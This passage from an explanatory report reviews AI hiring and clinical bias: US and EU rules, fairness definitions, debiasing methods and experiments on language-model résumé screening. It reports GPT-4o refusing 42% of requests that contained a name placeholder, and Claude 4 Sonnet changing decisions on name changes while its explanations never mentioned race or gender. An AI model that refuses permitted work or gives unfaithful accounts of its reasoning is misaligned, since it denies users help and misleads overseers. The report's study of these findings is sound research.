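Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have committed a civil rights violation if their use of AI in hiring has a discriminatory effect. Employers may not use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must give notice that they use AI. The state's draft rules on notices would require employers to name the tool and its vendor and keep records for four years, but the state had postponed its hearing on them by 2 June, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

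California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias. The Illinois and California laws both protect people over 40, but neither requires an audit.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by obliging companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state delayed the act and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It covers decisions about health care as well as jobs. Companies must tell people that they used an automated system, and after an unfavourable decision people can correct wrong data and sometimes have a person reconsider. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again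 Amends Landmark AI Law* adds that many industries are exempt and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

These rights are more useful to someone whose record contains a mistake than to an older applicant whose graduation year is recorded correctly but makes their score too low.

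Connecticut passed its law in the same month. An employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by saying that software made the decision. That clause took effect in October 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that courts may count good anti-bias testing in an employer's favour, taking into account how recent it was and what it found. Employers therefore have a reason to test, although the law does not require it. From October 2027, employers must also tell applicants which tool they use, what it is for and what data it analyses. A separate proposal, Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 435* (2026), included a link to a bias audit in the notice.

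### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers of such systems must use data that is representative enough for the purpose, check it for biases likely to cause discrimination and correct any they find. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must describe how well the system works for particular groups. Employers must arrange human oversight of the system and tell applicants that it is in use.

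The Act lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. EU privacy law does not class age as sensitive data, so bias by age should be easier to test. But the Act does not prescribe an impact ratio or make companies publish results by age.

The hiring duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the hiring duties to December 2027 at the latest and the device duties to August 2028.

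### Rules for clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, sex, age or disability in federally funded health care. Under a 2024 rule, American hospitals have a duty that employers lack: they must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care decision tools use these attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The duty began in May 2025.

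Checking a tool's inputs is a weak way to find bias. Optum's cost model did not use race, but the rule would have applied to it because it used age and sex. An X-ray model may use only an image as input and still miss disease more often in some groups. The general ban on discrimination covers such a model, but the hospital might never identify it as one to check. The rule also does not require hospitals to calculate error rates by group.

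Under a second federal rule, developers of certified software for electronic health records have had to describe any predictive tool they supply with it since January 2025. This description, sometimes called a model card, covers how well the training data represented patients by characteristics such as race, sex and age, and how the developer tested for fairness. A hospital could learn from it that a model had hardly any training data from people over 80. The rule lets developers choose the fairness measure, and in December 2025 the health department proposed abolishing the model-card requirement.

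The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, which excludes some tools that only advise doctors. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that makers of AI devices report performance by age, sex, race and other relevant characteristics, but even final guidance is not binding. The same month, the FDA proposed that makers of pulse oximeters test them on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones. Its 2013 guidance recommended at least ten people, of whom as few as two needed to have dark skin.

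### Which rules would reveal a gap?

| Rule | Results by group | Age | Small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City audits | Required and published | Not covered | Ratio optional below 2% of the data |
| Illinois and California discrimination rules | Not required | Protected | No separate test |
| Connecticut and Colorado notices | Not required | No separate test | No separate test |
| EU AI Act | In the instructions, where appropriate | Can be included | No minimum number |
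| US rule on patient care tools | Not required | Protected | No separate test |
| US health-record rule | Developer chooses the measure | Training data described | Training data described |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Recommended | Included | Depends on the test sample |

Laws against age bias do not require the measurements that would reveal bias against older job applicants. The only law that requires published measurements, New York City's, leaves out age. The city could fix this by adding age bands to its audits, but employers would then need a separate record of applicants' ages.

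Reporting results separately for a small patient group is not enough, because a detection rate based on a handful of cases, like the one for Hispanic patients in the amyloidosis study, is weak evidence of how well a model works. Regulators could set a minimum number of cases for each group and let hospitals pool their patients to reach it. They would also need each hospital's own results, since a model that works well on the pooled patients may still fail at one hospital.

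## Definitions of fairness and methods of correcting a model

Debiasing means changing a model's data, training or decision rule to reduce a measured difference between groups. A developer first has to decide which difference to reduce, because a model that is fair by one common definition is often unfair by another.

### Three definitions of a fair model

Let D = 1 if a model selects someone for an interview or extra care, and D = 0 if it does not. As before, A is the protected attribute and Y\* is the person's true ability or illness.

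Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, means that the model selects the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | A = 1) = P(D = 1 | A = 0).

The impact ratio is then 1.

Equal error rates, also called equalised odds, means that the model makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups:

P(D = 0 | Y\* = 1, A = 1) = P(D = 0 | Y\* = 1, A = 0)

P(D = 1 | Y\* = 0, A = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y\* = 0, A = 0).

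Equalized odds requires a model to have the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate for every group. The false negative rate is the share of people with the ability or illness whom the model misses, and the false positive rate is the share of people without it whom the model selects. Some developers require only equal false negative rates, which they call equal opportunity.

Equal predictive value means that being selected is equally good evidence in both groups:

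P(Y\* = 1 | D = 1, A = 1) = P(Y\* = 1 | D = 1, A = 0).

Predictive parity requires that if 80% of the younger people a model selects can do the job, 80% of the older people it selects should be able to do it too. Calibration is a similar requirement for scores. In each group, about 30% of patients with a risk score of 30% should turn out to be ill.

A doctor who has to act on an alarm cares about its predictive value, while a patient who is ill cares more about the false negative rate. Hoche and colleagues chose equal detection for their intensive-care model because a missed circulatory failure can kill. (Their list of criteria defines equalised odds as equal AUROC, which is not the usual meaning. Two groups can have the same AUROC but different error rates at the cut-off a hospital uses.) Hiring audits rely on selection rates partly because they are the easiest to check, as calculating them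 doesn't require knowing Y\*.

### Why the definitions conflict

In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 patients in one group have a disease, as do 20 of 100 in another. A model detects 80% of the ill patients in each group, and 80% of the patients it flags in each group are ill.

| | Half are ill | A fifth are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 50 | 20 |
| Ill patients flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 10 | 4 |
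| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

A healthy person in the group with more disease is four times as likely to get a false alarm. This follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that is ill, m the false negative rate and v the predictive value. The model correctly flags a share p(1 − m) of the group, and each correct alarm comes with (1 − v)/v false ones. Dividing the false alarms by the healthy share, 1 − p, gives

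false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If the predictive value v is 80% and the miss rate m is 20%, the false positive rate is 0.2 × p/(1 − p), where p is the share of the group that is ill. The rate must therefore be 20% in a group where half the people are ill and 5% in a group where a fifth are ill. If the hospital raised the rate to 20% in the healthier group and kept detection the same, the model would flag 16 healthy people and 16 ill people out of every 100, and the predictive value in that group would fall to 50%.

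Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates. If two groups have the same false negative rate m and false positive rate f, their selection rates differ by (1 − m − f) times the difference in p, the share of each group that is ill. The selection rates are equal only if illness is equally common in both groups or if the model flags healthy and ill people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

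The theorem shows that a model that makes some mistakes cannot have the same false negative rate, false positive rate and predictive value in groups with different rates of disease. It does not prevent a developer from improving the model for everyone. The conflict is small when the groups' disease rates are similar. If 20% of one group and 22% of the other were ill, the false positive rates in the example would be 5% and 5.6%.

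Some gaps between groups are avoidable despite the theorem. In the earlier example of 200 job applicants, 60 out of 100 in each age group could do the job, so a model that passed exactly those 120 people would satisfy all three definitions. Someone who used past hiring decisions to measure who could do the job would see rates of 45% and 30%, and might wrongly conclude that the groups differed in ability and that some unfairness was unavoidable.

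### Better data and better labels

When a model performs badly for a group because it has too few records from that group, the direct remedy is to collect more. The developer needs cases from several hospitals or employers, with outcomes that someone has checked, and must reserve enough of them for a separate test. Resampling is a cheaper substitute that uses the group's existing records more often in training. This gives the group more weight, but repeating the records of 50 patients ten times adds no new patients to the data.

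When the label is bad, the remedy is instead to retrain the model on a closer measure of Y\*, as researchers did with the health algorithm that predicted costs. Hoche and colleagues compared this remedy with more common ones on their intensive-care model, which often missed failures in neurological patients. Changing the definition of failure narrowed the gap in detection from 34.6 to 18.5 percentage points, but slightly worsened results for patients with respiratory problems. Recalibrating the scores for each group of patients and training separate models, which both keep the existing label, did not help the neurological patients.

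### Reweighing past decisions

Reweighing leaves the labels alone and changes how much each record counts in training. A record from group a with label y gets the weight

w = P(a)P(y) / P(a, y).

The weight for older applicants who were hired is P(older) × P(hired) / P(older, hired). The numerator is the share of records that would be in this category if age group and hiring were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Of the 200 applicants, 100 were older, 75 were hired, and 30 were both, so P(older) = 0.5, P(hired) = 0.375, and P(older, hired) = 0.15. The weight is therefore 0.5 × 0.375 / 0.15 = 1.25.

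| Record | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, hired | 45 | 0.83 | 37.5 |
| Younger, rejected | 55 | 1.14 | 62.5 |
| Older, hired | 30 | 1.25 | 37.5 |
| Older, rejected | 70 | 0.89 | 62.5 |

In the weighted data, recruiters appear to have hired 37.5% of each group. But the formula doesn't include ability, so the weights would have been the same if the recruiters had judged everyone correctly and only 45 younger and 30 older people could do the job. The 30 able older applicants whom recruiters turned away are still recorded as rejections, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the 40 who could not do the job.

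Reweighing narrows the gap in scores but doesn't close it. A model that saw age and ability gave able younger applicants 0.75 and able older ones 0.50 before reweighing, and 0.69 and 0.58 after it. A cut-off of 0.6 still passes every able younger applicant and no able older one. The gap remains because the weights also count unable younger applicants more heavily and unable older ones less. In the weighted data, about 64% of older applicants are able, compared with 55% of younger ones, but both groups have the same hiring rate, so an able older applicant is still less likely to be hired.

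### Constraints and separate cut-offs

A developer can also build a fairness rule into the training itself. Ordinary training minimises the average error. Constrained training does the same but allows only models whose gap stays below a limit, or else adds a penalty and minimises

average error + λ × gap,

where a larger λ gives the gap more importance. The gap can be a difference in selection rates or in error rates.

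Suppose the firm has 75 interviews to offer, and the original model gave its 75 highest scores to 60 younger and 15 older applicants. If the firm requires selection rates within one point of each other, it could invite 38 younger and 37 older people, all able to do the job. The rule works here because the two groups are equally able. If only 45 younger and 30 older applicants could do the job, the same rule would bring in seven older applicants who could not and leave out seven younger ones who could. A constraint on selection rates therefore assumes that the groups are equally able, which cannot be confirmed from the records. A constraint on error rates has a different weakness, because a model that perfectly copies biased recruiters already satisfies it.

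Adversarial training penalises a model for encoding the protected attribute, rather than for a gap between groups. A second model is trained to predict the attribute from the main model's internal features, and the main model is adjusted until those predictions fail. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, tested this on résumé scorers, along with a method that finds and deletes words acting as proxies. Each of their 24,000 synthetic profiles had a fair score calculated from qualifications and a second score that marked women down, and they trained the scorers on the second. They report that removing the gender information kept the scorers from reproducing the bias. Because the profiles were synthetic, they could compare the results with a fair score, which real employers don't have.

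Group-specific thresholds are applied last, after training. The firm keeps the scores of 0.75 and 0.50 but sets a cut-off of 0.6 for younger applicants and 0.4 for older ones, so all 120 able people pass. This method is simple and does not require access to the model's internals. However, the firm must know each applicant's age when it decides, so it cannot combine this method with blinding. The method also leaves the order of applicants within each group unchanged, so if the model ranks older applicants inaccurately, a lower cut-off lets in more of them but not necessarily the most able.

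### A test on older applicants

Most experiments with these methods concern race or sex. *Mitigating Age Biases in Resume Screening AI Models* (Harris, 2023) also examines age. Harris took 12 CVs for a mid-level computing job and altered them to suggest different races, sexes and ages (around 35 or 55). He asked 144 online workers whom they would interview, trained a neural network on their answers, and applied corrections from two free toolkits, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn. With each toolkit he combined three methods, including adversarial training.

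| Who decided | Younger invited | Older invited | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 75.3% | 53.1% | 0.71 |
| Model, uncorrected | 75.8% | 52.5% | 0.69 |
| Model, AI Fairness 360 | 65.4% | 62.9% | 0.96 |
| Model, Fairlearn | 67.1% | 61.2% | 0.91 |

The corrections removed most of the gap but left the total number of invitations almost unchanged, so younger applicants lost about as many as older ones gained. That is reasonable when interviews are scarce. But three executive recruiters had judged all 12 CVs good enough for an interview, so the corrected model still rejected more than a third of suitable applicants, although it spread these mistakes more evenly between the age groups.

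Harris concluded that age bias is harder to remove than bias by race or sex, but his evidence is weak. By his measure, AI Fairness 360 removed 78% of the difference by age, 82% by sex and 88% by race, and the difference by age was the largest to begin with. His measure also gives an original age gap of 30.8 points, although his selection rates of 75.8% and 52.5% differ by 23.3 points. Twelve CVs are too few to show how the toolkits would perform on a real pool of applicants, and Harris expected them to do worse there.

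### Levelling down in medical imaging

The easiest way to close a gap in error rates between groups is to make the model perform worse for the better-served group, which is called levelling down. Suppose a model detects 90 of 100 ill patients in one group and 70 of 100 in another. Suppressing 20 correct alarms in the first group makes the false negative rates equal, but it leaves 20 more patients undiagnosed and helps nobody.

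Whether levelling down counts as progress depends on the goal. Hoche and colleagues distinguish an egalitarian goal of making the gap as small as possible from a maximin goal of making the result for the worst-off group as good as possible. Levelling down satisfies the egalitarian goal but does nothing for the maximin one, since the worst-off group still has 70 detections. In medicine the maximin goal seems clearly better, because missing one patient's diagnosis does not help another patient.

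Levelling down happens in practice. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) found that the methods that achieved equalised odds did so by worsening performance for all groups. Methods that aimed to help the worst-served group did no better than simply balancing the training data.

A larger study was more encouraging, at least for the hospital that supplied the data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston chest X-rays, using six training methods and many settings across four diagnostic tasks. With ordinary training, false negative rates for an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some corrected models closed that gap with a similar AUROC, both overall and for the worst-served group. Successful methods included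 adversarial training and one that gives extra weight to the group with the largest errors.

The improvement came with drawbacks that AUROC does not measure. On the task of recognising X-rays with no disease, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, as one would expect from the theorem. They also had lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of their positive results were right. The findings of the two studies may therefore conflict less than they seem to, since whether a corrected model looks worse depends on the measure used.

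Smaller comparisons also give mixed results. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six approaches on the NIH collection, including programs that edit the images to make signs of age and sex less distinct. The approaches did not differ significantly in how widely AUROC varied between groups, but one of the image-editing programs had the lowest AUROC for the worst-served group. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) replaced only the final layer of an X-ray model with a set of decision trees. This narrowed gaps by sex, age and race about as much as, or more than, adversarial training or reweighting did. It also took a fraction of the computation and maintained overall accuracy.

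Developers can also intervene earlier, when software turns a scanner's raw signals into a picture. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) tested corrections at that stage. The best result came from a correction aimed at equalised odds, which reduced the typical gap between the sexes by 16.5%. The effects varied with the disease and the attribute.

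### Whether fairness survives at a new hospital

A hospital that buys a corrected model needs it to be fair to its own patients. Yang and colleagues tested their Boston models on five other datasets, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness transferred less reliably. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three others, the correlation between gaps in Boston and elsewhere was positive but weak. Fairness by age in detecting fluid around the lungs, however, transferred almost perfectly.

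A gap between men and women can appear when a model is used at a new hospital. One model, trained on Stanford's X-rays to recognise images with no disease, wrongly cleared ill men and ill women there about equally often. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. The Boston images or patients differed from Stanford's in a way that affected women more, and a correction made at Stanford could not have accounted for that difference.

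Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model that would stay fair. Choosing models whose internal features revealed least about patients' age, sex or race led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston, and adversarial training did best of the methods. This is a useful hint, but the published P value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ greatly exaggerates its certainty, apparently because the test treated resampled versions of 42 comparisons as separate evidence. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the evidence on whether the Boston models' racial fairness transfers comes from a single outside hospital.

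The buyer therefore has to test the model again on its own patients, separately for each group. Yang and colleagues note that the FDA does not require developers to validate their models at outside hospitals.

### Telling a language model to be fair

An employer that uses a commercial chatbot cannot reweight the model's training data, but it can add an instruction not to discriminate, which works in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several models matched résumés with names suggesting black or white, male or female applicants, along with one of four anti-bias instructions. The differences in interview rates between these groups were close to zero.

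The researchers then made the task more like real hiring by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the instructions against bias still in place, differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared in favour of black and female applicants. Adding details about Meta widened the racial gap in Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

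The gaps remained about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, which suggests that those phrases did not cause the shift. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in one set-up, but the gap returned when the researchers added the instruction to be selective. The reasoning also did not help detect the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

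Most research published in 2026 finds that instructions are an unreliable way to correct bias. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, repeated the experiment in Japanese with five models and 60 résumés. On a ten-point scale, the models scored the same résumé 0.16 points higher under a woman's name. An instruction to disregard name and gender reduced this gap to 0.14, a change that could easily be due to chance. Replacing the name with a placeholder made the male and female versions identical, so it inevitably removed nearly all of the gap. This result does not show what would happen with résumés that reveal gender in other ways. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained it.

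Another approach is to give the model a fair-minded role. *Before a Human Reads the Name* had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. In one condition the model played a busy recruiter with no training in avoiding bias, and in the other a senior expert with fairness training who used standard methods. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. Playing the expert narrowed the gap in some models and widened it in others. The male and female versions also differed in some descriptive wording, such as "technical lead" and "people manager", so only part of the gap came from the name, title and pronouns.

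Asking a model for its reasons does not reliably reduce bias. Tan and colleagues found that it tended to increase bias across their 18 models, though the effect varied by model. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that neither asking for reasons nor a statement about diversity and fairness consistently reduced gender bias. Asking for reasons did make the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. The study's measure of bias is based on P values, so it reflects the strength of the evidence for a gap more than its size. The finding about hiring rates does not depend on that measure.

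The direction of bias can also change from one model to another, as it did for race in the audit by Gao and colleagues. An employer that had added points for black applicants to offset the gap in GPT-3.5-turbo's scores could have created a new gap by upgrading to a newer model.

### Editing a language model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model itself. As a language model reads a résumé, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Concepts such as gender often correspond to a direction in this space, so that moving along it makes the text register as more male or more female. The edit works as follows:

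1. Run the model on texts about men and on texts about women, and average the activations for each.
2. Take the difference between the averages, rescale it, and call the resulting direction u.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads a new résumé, move its activations v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activations lie along the direction. If men's résumés average 4 and women's average 2, the correction moves every résumé to 3. Karvonen and Marks applied the same correction for race, at every layer.

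The researchers edited four open-weight models, which reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to less than 1. Although they had found the directions using synthetic texts, the edit also worked on real résumés, even when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically black college, which deleting names would not have removed.

Editing the models mostly caused small drops in their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Three of the models lost 0.1 to 1.1 points, and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. A fairer comparison with prompting would also test whether the edited models chose better applicants, but the experiment did not measure applicants' ability. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so a firm that rents a commercial chatbot has to rely on the developer to apply it.

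Neither Karvonen and Marks nor the 2026 experiments on instructions tested age. This gap matters because Bone and colleagues found that post-training tends to move choices against older applicants. *AGR* (2024) used a training reward for performing equally well across age groups and reported less bias on sets of questions about age, but it did not test hiring decisions. Because age goes together with experience, an internal edit that removes the direction separating older from younger applicants could also stop older applicants from getting credit for their experience, a problem that an edit for gender mostly avoids.

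### Corrections that the law may forbid

A correction that helps a disadvantaged group can be disparate treatment. Since 1991, Title VII has barred American employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that set one passing score for black applicants and another for white applicants would probably break this rule, even if it meant to correct a bias in the scores. It is less clear whether the rule covers reweighing or constrained training, which use race or sex while building the model but apply one cut-off to everybody. Collecting more data or choosing a better label is legally safer, because neither requires treating applicants differently by group.

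The 1991 rule does not mention age. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the federal age law does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. A lower cut-off for applicants over 50 would therefore be easier to defend than one based on race or sex, though some states, including New York, protect younger adults from age discrimination too.

Health care has no direct equivalent of the ban on separate cut-offs, but Section 1557's general ban on discrimination still applies. A hospital could justify separate cut-offs by age or sex more easily than by race, because differences by age or sex more often have a medical basis.

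EU law allows some positive action but restricts automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that allowed individual consideration of each candidate. A program that adds points to every woman's score looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*. EU law also lets member states permit different treatment by age if it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. An employer that wanted a lower cut-off for older applicants would need evidence that its scores understate their ability, and past hiring records alone cannot provide that evidence.

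## Whether corrected systems can choose job applicants better than recruiters do

An imperfect correction may still be worth making if the recruiters it would replace are more biased than the corrected model. This comparison is the basis of an optimistic argument associated with the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Jens Ludwig, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It has four premises:

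1. Recruiters discriminate.
2. Bias in a model is easier to detect and fix than bias in a recruiter.
3. A corrected model chooses applicants at least as well as recruiters do.
4. The advantage survives when employers put the model to use.

If all four are true, employers could hire more fairly, and at least as well, by giving a corrected model some of the work recruiters now do. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, suggests that critics of algorithms often use the wrong benchmark. He argues that a model trained on past decisions will almost never be free of bias, but it can still be less biased than the people who made those decisions.

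### How much recruiters discriminate

In 2004 Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand published a correspondence audit of employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, got 50% more callbacks than equivalent résumés with distinctively black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). The difference was about 3.2 percentage points, because only 6.5% of the résumés with black names got a callback.

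Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger audit in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies, and employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the average rate for black applicants. Some later papers give a smaller gap for this study. Gao and colleagues, for example, quote an adjusted figure of 1.6 points and conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points was larger than the employers'. The model's gap is almost the same as the original figure of 2.1 points.

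Individual companies differed widely from the average. The most discriminatory fifth of the firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms that they could say with high confidence were discriminating. Men and women had similar contact rates overall because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Replacing recruiters with an unbiased model would therefore change a lot at some firms and very little at others.

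These audits measure employers' decisions, which software may influence. However, the gaps varied little according to which outside company ran a firm's hiring website, so screening algorithms probably did not cause the differences between firms.

Kline and colleagues found a smaller penalty for age. Applicants whose high-school graduation date implied they were over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to hear back. But many employers would not consider a 42-year-old old. In *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, Neumark, Burn and Button (2015) sent more than 40,000 applications, including some from applicants close to retirement. They found robust evidence of discrimination against older women, especially those nearest retirement age, and considerably less evidence of it against older men.

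The evidence therefore supports the first premise well for black applicants and older women, on average across employers. The evidence is weaker for older men, and an employer cannot assume that the premise applies to its own recruiters.

### Whether a model's bias is easier to find and fix

A researcher can run a model on thousands of matched résumés, as Gao and colleagues did. A recruiter would soon notice the repetition, so Kline and colleagues had to apply for thousands of real vacancies, and they still could not confidently classify most of the 108 firms. An employer can also test a model before it affects any applicants.

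Recruiters' bias is hard to correct. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) reviews research on the usual remedies. Exercises meant to reduce bias have worked in laboratory studies, but there is less evidence that they work in real organisations. Adding women to a recruiting committee can hurt female applicants. In the audit by Kline and colleagues, however, racial gaps were much smaller at firms that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers. This suggests that centralised hiring may help, although such firms could differ in other ways.

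To judge whether a hiring model harms a group of applicants, an auditor needs to know how recruiters would have treated the same people, because the model's weights alone don't show this. Suppose recruiters take 10 points off the scores of applicants who have no experience, and a model takes off four. The model's rules would seem to harm inexperienced applicants, but they would do better under the model than under the recruiters. Cowgill found that the weights in one hiring algorithm often had the opposite sign from its effect on applicants.

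An audit also has to cover how an employer uses the model. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés and 14 jobs, and asked for judgements in six forms. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When the models compared two résumés, their order affected which one the models chose. The researchers found little or no bias linked to names, but an employer could still get arbitrary decisions by asking for them in the wrong form.

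The main weakness of the second premise is that only people with access to a model can rerun it. Li, Raymond and Bergman note that most firms do not disclose how their hiring algorithms work. Castleman, Shen and colleagues at Princeton University point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) that customers cannot judge a tool's reliability without minimum standards or open test data. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs cannot see the results of the company's bias tests. Bias that a vendor could easily detect may therefore be hard for a rejected applicant to investigate.

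Detecting a bias does not guarantee that it can be corrected, as the failed attempts to correct language models by instruction show. But a developer can change a model, rerun the test and see whether the gap has closed more quickly and cheaply than anyone could do the same with a recruiting department.

### How a model can improve on the choices it learned from

The third premise seems to conflict with the way label bias works, since the model learns from biased recruiters. Cowgill argues that the model can still choose better than they do because recruiters are inconsistent. They sometimes interview people they would normally reject, and the results of those interviews show what they have been missing.

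Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two applicants to interview. The stronger applicant has a 60% chance of passing and the weaker one has a 40% chance, but the recruiter is biased against the stronger one's group. The firm records who got an offer and counts everyone else as a failure, including applicants it never interviewed. Let q be the probability that the recruiter chooses the stronger applicant. A model trained on these records will give the stronger applicant a score of q × 60% and the weaker one (1 − q) × 40%.

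| | Recruiters with a moderate bias | Recruiters with a strong bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that they interview the stronger applicant (q) | 45% | 30% |
| Interviews that lead to an offer | 49% | 46% |
| Model's score for the stronger applicant | 27% | 18% |
| Model's score for the weaker applicant | 22% | 28% |
| Applicant the model always chooses | Stronger | Weaker |
| Interviews that lead to an offer when the model chooses | 60% | 40% |

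In this example, the model chooses better than the recruiters if q is above 40% and worse if q is lower. In general, the threshold is p₀/(p₀ + p₁), where p₁ is the stronger applicants' probability of passing and p₀ is the weaker applicants' probability. If recruiters almost never give older applicants a chance, a model trained on their decisions never will. Cowgill adds that a model predicts past decisions best when the recruiters were consistent, which is also when it is most likely to copy their bias.

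A firm that recorded whom it interviewed could do better in both cases by dividing offers by interviews, which would give the correct figures of 60% and 40%. This works only if the recruiters' occasional exceptions are unrelated to ability and the interviews are fair. If interviewers also mark down the stronger applicant's group, the model learns from a biased outcome, and Cowgill shows that once this bias passes a certain point, no amount of inconsistency among recruiters can make up for it.

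### An algorithm that chose software engineers

Cowgill tested the theory at a multinational company that was hiring software engineers for one location. The company trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer. The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of the 800 automatically got an interview. The other half went through the usual human screening, as did everyone with a lower score. The interviewers and applicants did not know about the experiment.

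Human screeners would have approved about half of the 800 anyway, and another fifth withdrew. The remaining 30%, whom only the algorithm would have interviewed, were the most informative group. They passed their interviews 37% of the time and were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners approved. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day.

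Lines of code are a crude measure of an engineer's work, though the company required colleagues to review each contribution, which limits padding. The other measures depend on the company's own interviewers, so they show that the algorithm found people the company wanted to hire, but not necessarily people who were better by an independent standard. The published paper is also an unfinished draft, with blanks in place of some numbers. It gives the advantage in accepting offers as 18% in the summary but about 15% in the main text.

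The algorithm helped women, racial minorities and applicants who lacked referrals, degrees from elite colleges or work experience. Cowgill reports no results by age. The benefit to inexperienced applicants may have gone mainly to young people, so the experiment is not evidence that older engineers would gain.

### A model that takes chances on unfamiliar applicants

Li, Raymond and Bergman compared two kinds of model with recruiters at a large American company. They used 88,666 applications that the company received between 2016 and 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

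The first, ordinary model chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second, an exploring model, added a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose one applicant's predicted chance is 20%, give or take two points, and another's is 18%, give or take eight. The ordinary model would interview the first applicant. The exploring model compares the upper ends of the two ranges, 22% and 26%, and interviews the second. The interview's result then goes into the data and reduces the uncertainty about similar applicants.

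| Who chooses the interviewees | Interviewees eventually hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

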